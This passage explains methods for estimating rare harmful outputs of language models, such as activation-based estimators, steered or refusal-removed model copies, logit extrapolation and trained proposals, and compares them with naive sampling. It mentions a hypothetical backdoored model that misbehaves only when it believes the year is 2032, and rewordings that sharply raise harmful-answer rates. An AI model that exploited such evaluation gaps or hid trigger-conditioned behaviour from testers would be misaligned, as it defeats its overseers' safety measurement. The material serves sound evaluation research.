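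For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's once and count how many fall inside it instead of checking every pair. Wu and Hilton calculate that if both parts contribute equally, QLD needs about 1/√p inputs rather than 1/p, or 10,000 rather than 100 million when p is 1 in 100 million. If the event depends on a alone, recombining the parts doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed.

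### Which methods came closest

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true rate divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln(r) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true rate gets the lowest expected score by reporting the average of the rates they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

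An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. After this adjustment, naive sampling amounts to guessing the best constant. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions. Wu and Hilton also reported squared errors in the logarithm of the rate, and the last column converts these into the factor by which an estimate was typically wrong.

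| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 times |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

On average, the search methods performed best at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. Results varied a lot between kinds of prompt, however. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 for one kind of prompt and 2.30 for capitalised Python tokens, and QLD beat it on Spanish text.

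The search methods might have won by a wider margin with more work. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that more advanced sampling techniques could have outperformed both search methods, but that the researchers didn't implement any because they were more interested in activation methods.

The adjustment is a bigger problem for the ranking, because it uses the true rates. An evaluator who had those would have no need of an estimate. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without it, using a loss that stays finite at zero. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no successful input and returned zero. QLD became the strongest of the original methods, helped by the correction of a bug in its published code. On hexadecimal inputs to the four-layer model, with a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally,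 QLD scored 46, MHIS 309 and ITGIS 1,520. (Parulekar and Liu also tested a splitting estimator of their own, which often did better than QLD.)

The search methods' advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on an adjustment that couldn't be made in practice. Still, an estimate of zero is at least easy to recognize as a failure, whereas a proposal distribution that misses a route can produce a wrong figure that looks plausible.

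### The case for looking inside the model

Wu and Hilton preferred activation methods, even though search methods did better in their experiments, because a search method can only give a positive estimate if it finds an input that triggers the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string, but it is easy to estimate that string's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

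Hilton also describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would have to fake documents from 2032 convincingly enough to trigger the bad behaviour, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies. He suggests randomising the details they can't get right, such as the president's name. The model might, for example, have three neurons that each check one detail, and behave badly only when all three fire. An estimator that used the model's internals could detect this and give the combination a positive probability, even if no tester ever produced a document that made all three fire.

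ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a similar example in which three independent conditions each hold with probability one in a million, so all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition separately would take about three million samples in total, compared with 10¹⁸ for naive sampling. The estimate would be very rough, since each condition would appear only about once in a million samples.

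This estimate assumes, however, that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. QLD has the same problem. Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In the earlier example, QLD would return one in a million even if the extreme a's and b's always occurred on the same inputs, which would make the true rate one in a thousand. It would return the same estimate if they never occurred together, which would make the event impossible. The correlation could be zero in both cases because it is an average over all inputs, and the ordinary ones can offset the extremes.

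Wu and Hilton found signs of this problem. When they gave QLD many more samples than its budget allowed, it improved and then levelled off, still performing worse than the search methods. More samples should remove random error, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. They suggest that language models' activations include extreme values that remain dependent after whitening.

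The objection is stronger against QLD than against looking inside models in general. Treating SHA-256 as random works because it has no known structure that makes one output more likely than another. But training gives a network a lot of structure, and QLD examines only the last layer. A better method would have to account for the dependence that matters and treat only the rest as random.

### The matching sampling principle

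ARC has stated this hope as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Averaging k random runs of a network gives a squared error of about 1/k times the variance of a single run. ARC conjectures that some "mechanistic" estimator can do at least as well in about the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation need not make sense to a person, but it can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

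ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Naive sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator whose estimate was otherwise 0 would adjust only for those hundred inputs. Because they are a negligible share of the total, its estimate would stay near 0 unless its explanation gave a reason for the pattern to continue.

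As first stated, the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the estimates to be accurate on average over questions chosen at random from a large set. An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, and Hilton notes that a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a network, may be impossible to detect efficiently without help. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation using a comparable amount of computation.

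The evidence so far comes from much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the earlier experiments.) Their method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution (its means, covariances and higher-order statistics) and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs.

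In one test, the rare event was a unit near the end of the network exceeding a fixed threshold. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 naive samples. Naive sampling would need about six million samples to match that accuracy. This result is much better than QLD's, but the problem was easier, and the test did not involve harmful outputs or an agent's ability to complete a task. The method's advantage also shrinks as networks get deeper, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling even where it needs fewer arithmetic operations.

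Trained networks are harder because the method keeps only the simpler statistics, which matter most when the weights are random. Training can make particular complicated dependencies important, and the method would drop them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests supplying advice about which dependencies to keep and updating that advice at every training step, but nobody has yet shown how to do this for a trained language model. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

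## Using a less safe copy of the same model

ARC's search methods look for unusual inputs, but even when the input is fixed, the model may produce a harmful answer only rarely. Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) estimate how often this happens for one question at a time. They use a copy of the model, altered to refuse less often, as the proposal distribution.

### Ten thousand answers to each question

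Llama-3.1-8B was one of five models in the comparison of single answers with repeated sampling. The 313 harmful questions came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and contained no jailbreak text. A small model trained as a grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
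|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per question.

With this many samples, rare grading errors could produce a similar pattern. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even if the model were perfectly safe. For Olmo-3-7B, the grader flagged answers to only 18% of the questions, so if errors fall evenly across questions, its false-positive rate on that model's answers is at most about 1 in 50,000. The grader may err more often on other models, which word their refusals differently.

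### Building the proposal

Activation steering adjusts a model's activations while it writes, here to make it refuse less often. It needs no retraining, and the evaluator can choose how strongly to steer.

The original and the steered copy each assign a probability to every token in an answer. The answer's importance weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the original's probability divided by the copy's. Stronger steering makes the copy write harmful answers more often, but more of them are answers the original would hardly ever write, so the weights become erratic. Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original in two ways.

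One is mixing. Each token comes from a blend that gives the original model a share a:

blended probability = (1 − a) × copy's probability + a × original's probability

Every answer the original can produce then remains possible, and each token can multiply the weight by at most 1/a. The weight is therefore always finite, but it can still be very large because the per-token limits multiply. With a = 1/2, the limit for a 50-token answer is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

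The other is switching, in which the copy writes the first few tokens and the original writes the rest. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the sampling procedure as under the original, so only the opening affects the weight. Suppose the original begins with a particular compliant opening once in 5,000 answers, and half of those answers turn out harmful, for a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 10,000. If the copy uses that opening in half of its answers, a quarter of all samples will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,500, and the average is again 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples would give the rate to within about 5%, while naive sampling would need over three million samples for the same precision.

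To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, the researchers used the cross-entropy method, a standard tool of rare-event simulation. They drew a pilot batch of answers under many random settings, then looked for the setting with the highest value of

Σ weight × log(probability of the answer under that setting), summing over the harmful answers in the pilot

This favours a proposal that gives high probability to the harmful answers the original is most likely to produce. Scoring another setting takes one pass of the model over each pilot answer and no new samples. The researchers ran the pilot on a tenth of the questions, then applied the single best setting to all the questions. For every model, that setting gave a smaller squared error than the other steering strengths they tried.

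### Savings, and how close the copies come

Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to match its results. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 brute-force samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The reduction is far smaller than in the switching example because real harmful answers begin in many different ways and receive very different weights.

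Angell and colleagues also tried the method on questions that don't ask for anything harmful. They used 20 questions likely to draw out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 likely to draw out hallucination (making up facts), such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer of the two. All these experiments measure how often a model writes a certain kind of text, not whether an agent can complete a hazardous task.

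A later benchmark, *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), suggests that steered copies often produce the wrong kind of rare answer. The researchers drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. This gave them genuine examples of rare but easily recognised outputs, such as swear words or mentions of goblins, with rates down to 1 in 100,000. They then measured how far each proposal's hits were from the genuine ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which is zero when the distributions match.

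One prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, and about 1 in 18,000 of the model's answers contained a particular swear word. These genuine examples explained the phrase and swore in passing, while a steered copy of the model wrote near-gibberish containing the word. A proposal that used a system prompt instead of steering had a divergence of about 25, so a typical genuine example was e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times less likely among the proposal's hits than it should have been.

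Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples reduced the divergence to about 3, but took 3.7 million model calls. That many ordinary samples would contain about 200 hits, enough to measure the rate to within 7% without any proposal. Across the benchmark, Xun and colleagues found no method that needed little compute and also matched the genuine distribution closely. But proposals closer to that distribution gave better rate estimates. Sampling the opening tokens from a blend of the proposal and the original model, then the rest from the original model alone, brought every method they tried it on closer to the genuine distribution.

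### Estimates too small to check

The reference rates in the harmful-question experiment came from 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so they are noisy for rare events. A reference rate of 1 in 10,000 is based on one harmful answer, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded questions with no harmful answers in the 10,000 samples from the comparison, so the method's accuracy on the rarest events is unknown.

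Some of their estimates are far below this range. They estimate a 5.0 × 10⁻¹² chance that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Naive sampling would need about 200 billion attempts to produce one such answer. Ten thousand harmless answers only show that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would also be true if the rate were a million times higher than this estimate.

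An estimate can also be tiny because the search missed a harmful answer, such as one that the original model gives once in 100,000 attempts but the copy hardly ever writes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) adds up the original model's exact probabilities for the distinct harmful outputs that such a search finds. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the original model's rate of harmful outputs, provided the grader labels outputs correctly.

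### Rewordings and unseen questions

Estimating the rate for a single question takes little compute, so Angell and colleagues could measure the effect of rewording. They used Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each question. It refused to reword four questions about biological weapons or similar hazards, which left 309. The table gives the estimated rates for two questions.

| Subject of the question | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
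|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the researchers checked the high rates separately by drawing 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the questions with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of rewording is therefore real and large, but its exact size is less certain because nobody can check the very low estimates for the original wording. For Llama's answers about xenophobia, the table implies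 a two-million-fold increase, but 10,000 harmless answers to the original wording would only establish an increase of about a thousandfold.

An evaluator who knows how rates vary across questions can also forecast the worst one in a larger set. Let F(t) be the share of questions whose rate is at most t. If n new questions come independently from the same source, then

P(at least one has a rate above t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

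For example, if 1% of test questions have a rate above t, a hundred new questions have a 63% chance of including at least one with a rate above t. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used its values of F to forecast the worst rates in the other 70%. The forecasts were close at several thresholds.

This was an easy test, however. With a random split, almost every original question has rewordings in both parts, so the forecasts were for new wordings, not new subjects. Importance sampling supplied the rates for both parts, so the test would not reveal an error common to all its estimates. The formula also gives a zero chance of any rate above the highest in the test set, and extreme value theory is needed to estimate that chance.

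### Extending a line to the original model

Importance sampling draws from one proposal and corrects for the difference. Pernice and Aranguri instead measure how the rate changes along a path between two models, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They call this Logit Path Extrapolation. At one end is Qwen 3 4B, and at the other a variant that someone has altered to stop it refusing. At each token, they blend the two models' logits:

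blended logit = α × original's logit + (1 − α) × variant's logit

The blend equals the variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. It adapts a technique from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which uses the difference between two models to bring out rare behaviours rather than to estimate their rates.

Suppose a single token decides whether the model complies, with a probability of 1 in 2 for the variant and 1 in 10,000 for the original. Blending the logits interpolates the log-odds, so the chance of compliance is 9% at α = 0.25, 1% at α = 0.5 and 0.1% at α = 0.75. Once the rate is low, each increase of 0.25 in α divides it by about ten, so its logarithm falls almost linearly with α. An evaluator could measure the first few points with a few hundred answers and extend the line to the original.

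Pernice and Aranguri do this for each prompt as follows:

1. Start near the original, at α = 0.95, and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step until at least half comply.
2. Turn back towards the original and draw between 13 and 100 answers at each step, stopping when none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and read off its value at α = 1.

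If fewer than two steps produce any compliance, the method returns a default estimate of one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts.

Small errors in the slope matter because the line may extend far past the last measured point. Suppose the rate is 30% at α = 0.5 and falls tenfold with every further 0.1. The line then gives 3 in a million for the original model. If the fitted slope is 10% too shallow, the estimate is 9.5 in a million, about three times too high. The stopping rule may also flatten the line slightly. With 100 answers per step, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1%, so a blend with a true rate of 0.5% enters the fit only if its measured rate is, by chance, at least twice the true rate.

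### Ranking prompts and measuring rates

Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and kept those for which the original model never complied in 100 attempts. They then split these into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts, and used AUROC to measure how well each method's estimates separated the groups. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the other group. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

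Logit Path Extrapolation matched naive sampling with 20 times fewer attempts when it used 100 attempts at every step. Using only 10 attempts per step to find where the fit should start increased the reduction to 28 times, and varying the number of attempts used for the fit increased it to as much as 30 times.

This shows that the method can rank prompts, but not that its estimated rates are right. If every estimate were a thousand times too high, the AUROC would be the same. The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the method can tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 50,000, since prompts with either rate would almost always fall in the same group.

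The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the fully altered variant as its proposal. It had none of the adjustable steering, mixing, switching or tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the proposal close to the original model, so the result shows little about how the method compares with their full version.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) did check the rates themselves. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, which made certain insecure coding patterns rare. One was comparing secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. They then shifted the model's token scores in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning, far enough to make the failures common, and extrapolated back to the fine-tuned model.

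Their version needs only one point on the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average, over the failures sampled at that point, of how fast each failure's log-probability changes along the path. These changes can be computed directly from the models' token probabilities, so a single batch of 1,024 graded outputs is enough to estimate both the failure rate and the slope.

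They compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which used as many as 200,000 outputs. The rates went down to just under 1 in 10,000 for complete functions and a few in 100,000 for single expressions. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. Where both methods could give an answer, fitting a line through four points had a typical error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for the single-point version with the same total number of graded outputs. This is much better evidence for extrapolation than a ranking score, but it concerns short pieces of insecure code from one model, not an agent's success at a hazardous task.

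Reweighting and extrapolation also failed in different ways in the experiment. For single expressions, which each had essentially one way to fail, importance sampling with a tuned proposal was the most accurate method, although it needed about four times as many graded outputs. Complete functions could fail in several ways. In one case, the amplified model wrote none of the failing programs that appeared in the direct count, and both importance sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, while extrapolation was too high by a factor of 1.3. In another case, extrapolation was too low by a factor of eight.

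Reichherzer and colleagues stress that the straight line is an empirical pattern. Each token's log-odds change linearly along the path, but this doesn't guarantee that the log-rate of a failure spread over many tokens also changes linearly. The line also bends as failures approach 100%. On one task, the chosen point already had a failure rate of 68%, and the extrapolation would have been 11 times too high for one model and 71 times too high for another. After seeing this case, the method's designers added a rule that it gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails.

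### When the model lacks the skill

Both approaches require more access than most outside testers have. Steering requires changing activations inside the model, and blending requires the scores for every possible next token from two models with the same vocabulary. Developers have this access, as does anyone testing a model with published weights.

Grading errors distort importance sampling more than extrapolation. Suppose the original almost always refuses and the steered copy refuses half the time. A refusal from the copy then has a weight of about 2. If the grader mistakes one refusal in 1,000 samples for a harmful answer, the error adds 2 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. Extrapolation relies on measurements where compliance is common, so the same mistake would barely change a measured rate of 10%. A grader that misses a whole kind of harmful answer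 would bias both estimates.

The most important requirement for dangerous-capability tests is a variant that succeeds often. If a model must first agree to attempt a task, then

p = P(it attempts the task) × P(it succeeds, given an attempt)

A model that attempts the task once in 1,000 runs and succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a success rate of 1 in 10,000. A copy that never refuses would succeed in 10% of runs, so an evaluator could easily measure the copy's rate and use it to estimate the original's. But if a model always attempts the task and succeeds once in 10,000 runs, removing refusals would not raise its success rate. Claude Opus 4.6's Firefox exploits look much more like the second case.

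Even in the first case, an evaluator worried about someone who has the model's weights should measure the altered copy's rate directly instead of the original's, because that person can remove the model's refusals too.

A more skilled model could in principle replace the less safe one. Importance sampling would work poorly on long agent runs, because the weight is a product over every token. If the two models' probabilities differed by just 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight after a million tokens would be off by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. Extrapolation doesn't use weights, and Pernice and Aranguri say it could apply to any pass-or-fail test, including multi-turn conversations. An evaluator might therefore blend a model with a version trained to do the task and extrapolate the success rate back to the original model. But Pernice and Aranguri tested only refusals, and the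 success rate on a task that requires many correct steps in a row may not fall along a straight line.

Yang and colleagues point out that steering and tuning a proposal also require samples in which the event happens, and that collecting these can itself be a rare-event problem. This is a minor obstacle for refusals, since harmful requests and compliant answers are easy to obtain. But when a model has never completed a task, there may be no successes to learn from, which is one reason to train a proposal using some other signal of progress.

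## Training a proposal for events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues train a proposal without any examples of the event. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, keeps the prompt fixed and adjusts the parameters of a copy of the model until the copy often produces the event. The copy is still a language model, so the evaluator can compute the exact probability of anything it writes and correct for the change by importance sampling.

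### Small mismatches multiply

As with the steered copies, an output's importance weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, each the original's probability divided by the copy's. Suppose two kinds of output can produce the event. Training makes one kind much more likely, but the trained copy gives each token of the other kind 20% less probability than the original does. Each of those tokens multiplies the weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the weight is about 9 after 10 tokens and 70,000 after 50. A 50-token output of this kind is also about 70,000 times rarer in the copy's samples than in the original's, so most tests will miss such outputs and give an estimate that is too low.

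Random mismatches don't cancel out either. If each token's factor is off by about 20%, up or down, a typical weight is off by a factor of about 4 after 50 tokens and 1.4 million after 5,000.

### Scarce hits and uneven weights

Let h be the share of the copy's outputs that show the event, or "hits". Only hits contribute to the estimate, and the average contribution per output is p, so the weights of the hits must average p/h. Let D be the variance of those weights divided by the square of their average. The average squared contribution is then

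h × (p/h)² × (1 + D) = p²(1 + D)/h

Subtracting p² gives the variance of one contribution. Dividing by p² and by the number of samples, n, gives the squared relative error of the estimate:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − h)/h + D/h]

Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. In naive sampling every weight is 1, so D is zero, but h equals p, which makes the first term enormous. A proposal can make the first term small and still give a large error because of the second. If a third of its outputs are hits and all the hits have the same weight, 128 samples give a relative error of 12.5%. The error rises to 48% if D is 9, and to 154% if D is 100. D is zero only if the proposal makes every possible hit more likely by the same factor.

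### The training loop

Training has to raise h without letting D grow too large. Hits can't guide it at first because the copy hardly ever produces any, so Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a score that they can compute for any output and that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is the appearance of a particular token, the surrogate is the log probability that the copy gives this token, averaged over all positions, which can guide training even when the token never appears.

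Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Compute the surrogate for each output and subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model.
3. Change the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the result.
4. Use the importance weights in the batch to adjust the strength of the penalty.

After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the copy and draw fresh outputs for the estimate.

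The penalty is the KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the original's, added up over the positions in the output. This is easier to measure than D because it depends mainly on outputs that the copy writes often. The hits that contribute most to D are the ones the copy hardly ever writes, so a batch usually leaves them out and the estimate of D is far too low.

The last step uses the effective sample size, a standard measure of how evenly the weights w are spread:

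effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Ten equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine weights are 1 and the tenth is 91, the effective sample size is only 1.2, because a single sample determines almost the whole estimate. Iterative Unalignment divides the effective sample size by the number of samples and strengthens the penalty when the resulting share falls below a target. At first it uses the weights of the whole batch, with a target of 0.5%. In a batch of 128 the share is always at least 0.8%, so the feedback can only relax the penalty in this stage. Once a tenth of the batch are hits, it uses only the hits' weights, with a target of 10%. The share among hits estimates 1/(1 + D), so this target corresponds to a D of 9.

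A fixed penalty worked badly. When it was too weak, the copy concentrated on a few kinds of hit and the estimates were far too low, and when it was too strong, the copy produced too few hits.

### Finding a surrogate

A surrogate is harder to find for a realistic failure than for a single token. Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a command that destroys data. A score for the whole sequence would be hard to write, but the failure can't happen without the command, so the surrogate could favour outputs that contain it. In many samples, the copy would then issue the command without the necessary permissions. These samples waste computation but don't bias the estimate. A surrogate that favours only some of the ways a failure can happen is more harmful, because the copy may almost stop producing the others and the penalty can't restore them.

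The researchers did not test this example. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a copy to write the word "connect" and used it to estimate the rates of events that also required other words. The errors grew as the events required more words.

A proposal that almost always meets one necessary condition can also still produce the event only rarely. Suppose the agent issues the command in one run in 1,000 and has the permissions in one in 1,000 of those runs, so p is one in a million. Making the agent issue the command in almost every run raises the hit rate to only about one in 1,000.

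Xun and colleagues object more generally that someone has to design such a signal carefully for each behaviour. In their benchmark, which did not include Iterative Unalignment, they gave each method only a yes-or-no label for every output.

### Events with known rates

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. For 246 of the events, a chosen token had to appear when GPT-2 continued "Once upon a time" or Gemma-2 answered "Tell me a story". Another ten events required three chosen words, and 63 required a simple classifier to rate the text as profane.

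The true rates of the single-token events are unusually easy to measure. At every position, the model gives the target token some probability, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the rate from each ordinary output. About a million outputs were enough to measure a rate of 1.1 in a billion with a relative error of 1.3%, whereas naive sampling would need about five trillion. Iterative Unalignment did not use this shortcut, because most events don't have one. None of the three-word or profanity events was rarer than one in a million, so the evidence for rarer events comes entirely from single tokens.

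The table shows the number of samples needed on GPT-2 Small, with 10-token outputs, for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column is the compute used by naive sampling divided by the compute used by Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Event | True rate | Samples, naive | Samples, trained copy | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
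| "a", "the", "king", in that order | 3 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| One rare token (average of ten) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |

For common events, training takes far more computing time than it saves. For single tokens in the rarest group shown, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every output length and level of accuracy plotted. With 50-token outputs, factor-of-ten accuracy took an estimated 37 minutes of computing time, compared with about 25 days for naive sampling. The method did less well when the words could come in any order, because the copy had to cover every ordering. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for comparable tokens.

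### Scoring repeated estimates

After training, each estimate used only 128 samples. On GPT-2 tokens with rates below 1 in 10 million, the 95th percentile of the logarithmic error averaged 1.2, which means that 95% of estimates for a typical token were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

Yang and colleagues call this percentile the quantile log error. They prefer it to mean squared relative error partly because squared error penalizes underestimates so lightly. The estimates were worst for a token with a rate of about 1 in 10 billion, and mostly too low, yet squared error showed a larger improvement over naive sampling for this token than for any other. Squared error is also hard to measure because it can depend mostly on a few huge overestimates that are too rare to appear in several hundred repetitions, so a method may look more accurate than it is.

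A percentile has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of estimates are. Parulekar and Liu also object that squared logarithmic error is not a proper scoring rule, and this applies to the quantile version too. Someone who thinks a rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion gets the best score on either measure by reporting 1 in a million. But the expected number of harmful outputs depends on the average of the two rates, which is about 1 in 2,000.

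### Other ways to search

Several other methods used the same surrogate and did much worse, so the surrogate alone does not explain these results. One was a version of the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to tune their steering. In each round it tried 128 random steering vectors, scored one output from each, and moved towards the average of the best 30%. With 10-token outputs it sometimes did much better than naive sampling, but with 50-token outputs it showed no measurable gain.

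Twisted sequential Monte Carlo writes many outputs in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. On ten tokens it was, on average, slightly less efficient than naive sampling, because the copies ended up sharing a few openings. This was a simplified version that scored each opening by looking two tokens ahead. The usual method learns how to score openings, so the result may not apply to it.

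Yang and colleagues also tested the Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) on five tokens. The method is a random walk that repeatedly rewrites the ends of outputs. They allowed it 38% more computation than Iterative Unalignment. It gave reasonable estimates for the two most common tokens but never produced the other three, which had rates below 2 in a million. The researchers used the same settings for every token, so more tuning might have helped.

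### What stable weights can hide

An effective sample size is calculated only from the weights of the samples drawn. In the earlier example of a program with two flaws, the evaluator's proposal found only the rarer route to success. All 500 successes had the same weight, so their effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible, although the true value of D is about 900,000. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that routes the copy has never sampled can make D arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

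The common practice of stopping once the estimated variance is small enough has the same problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this criterion will very probably be met by the time the sample reaches a size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, whatever the original distribution and the proposal are. The effective sample size can be misleading even for routes that the proposal does sample. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the usual formula rests on too many approximations to be reliable, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) reports that it is highly unreliable for ordinary importance sampling when the weights have a heavy tail of extreme values.

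In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show how large the resulting error can be. They tuned two kinds of proposal, including one like that of Angell and colleagues, to find highly toxic stories from a small model. Both gave average estimates within 8% of the reference rate. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples to estimate the new, higher rate. These estimates were about 60% too low, because the proposals had undersampled the milder stories that now counted. Samples drawn only from the original model gave errors of 1% to 14%.

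### From rare words to hazardous tasks

The tests of Iterative Unalignment measure how often particular words or profanity appear in short outputs, not whether an agent can complete a hazardous task. The differences all make the agent's case harder. The surrogate score for a single token directly tracks the event, but nobody has a comparable score for progress towards a working exploit. An agent's attempt may also run to millions of tokens instead of 50.

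When Xun and colleagues moved from 50-token answers to answers of up to 2,048 tokens, every proposal they tried matched the genuine distribution less well. This happened even though one of the two behaviours they studied, falsely claiming to have a human body, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 ordinary answers.

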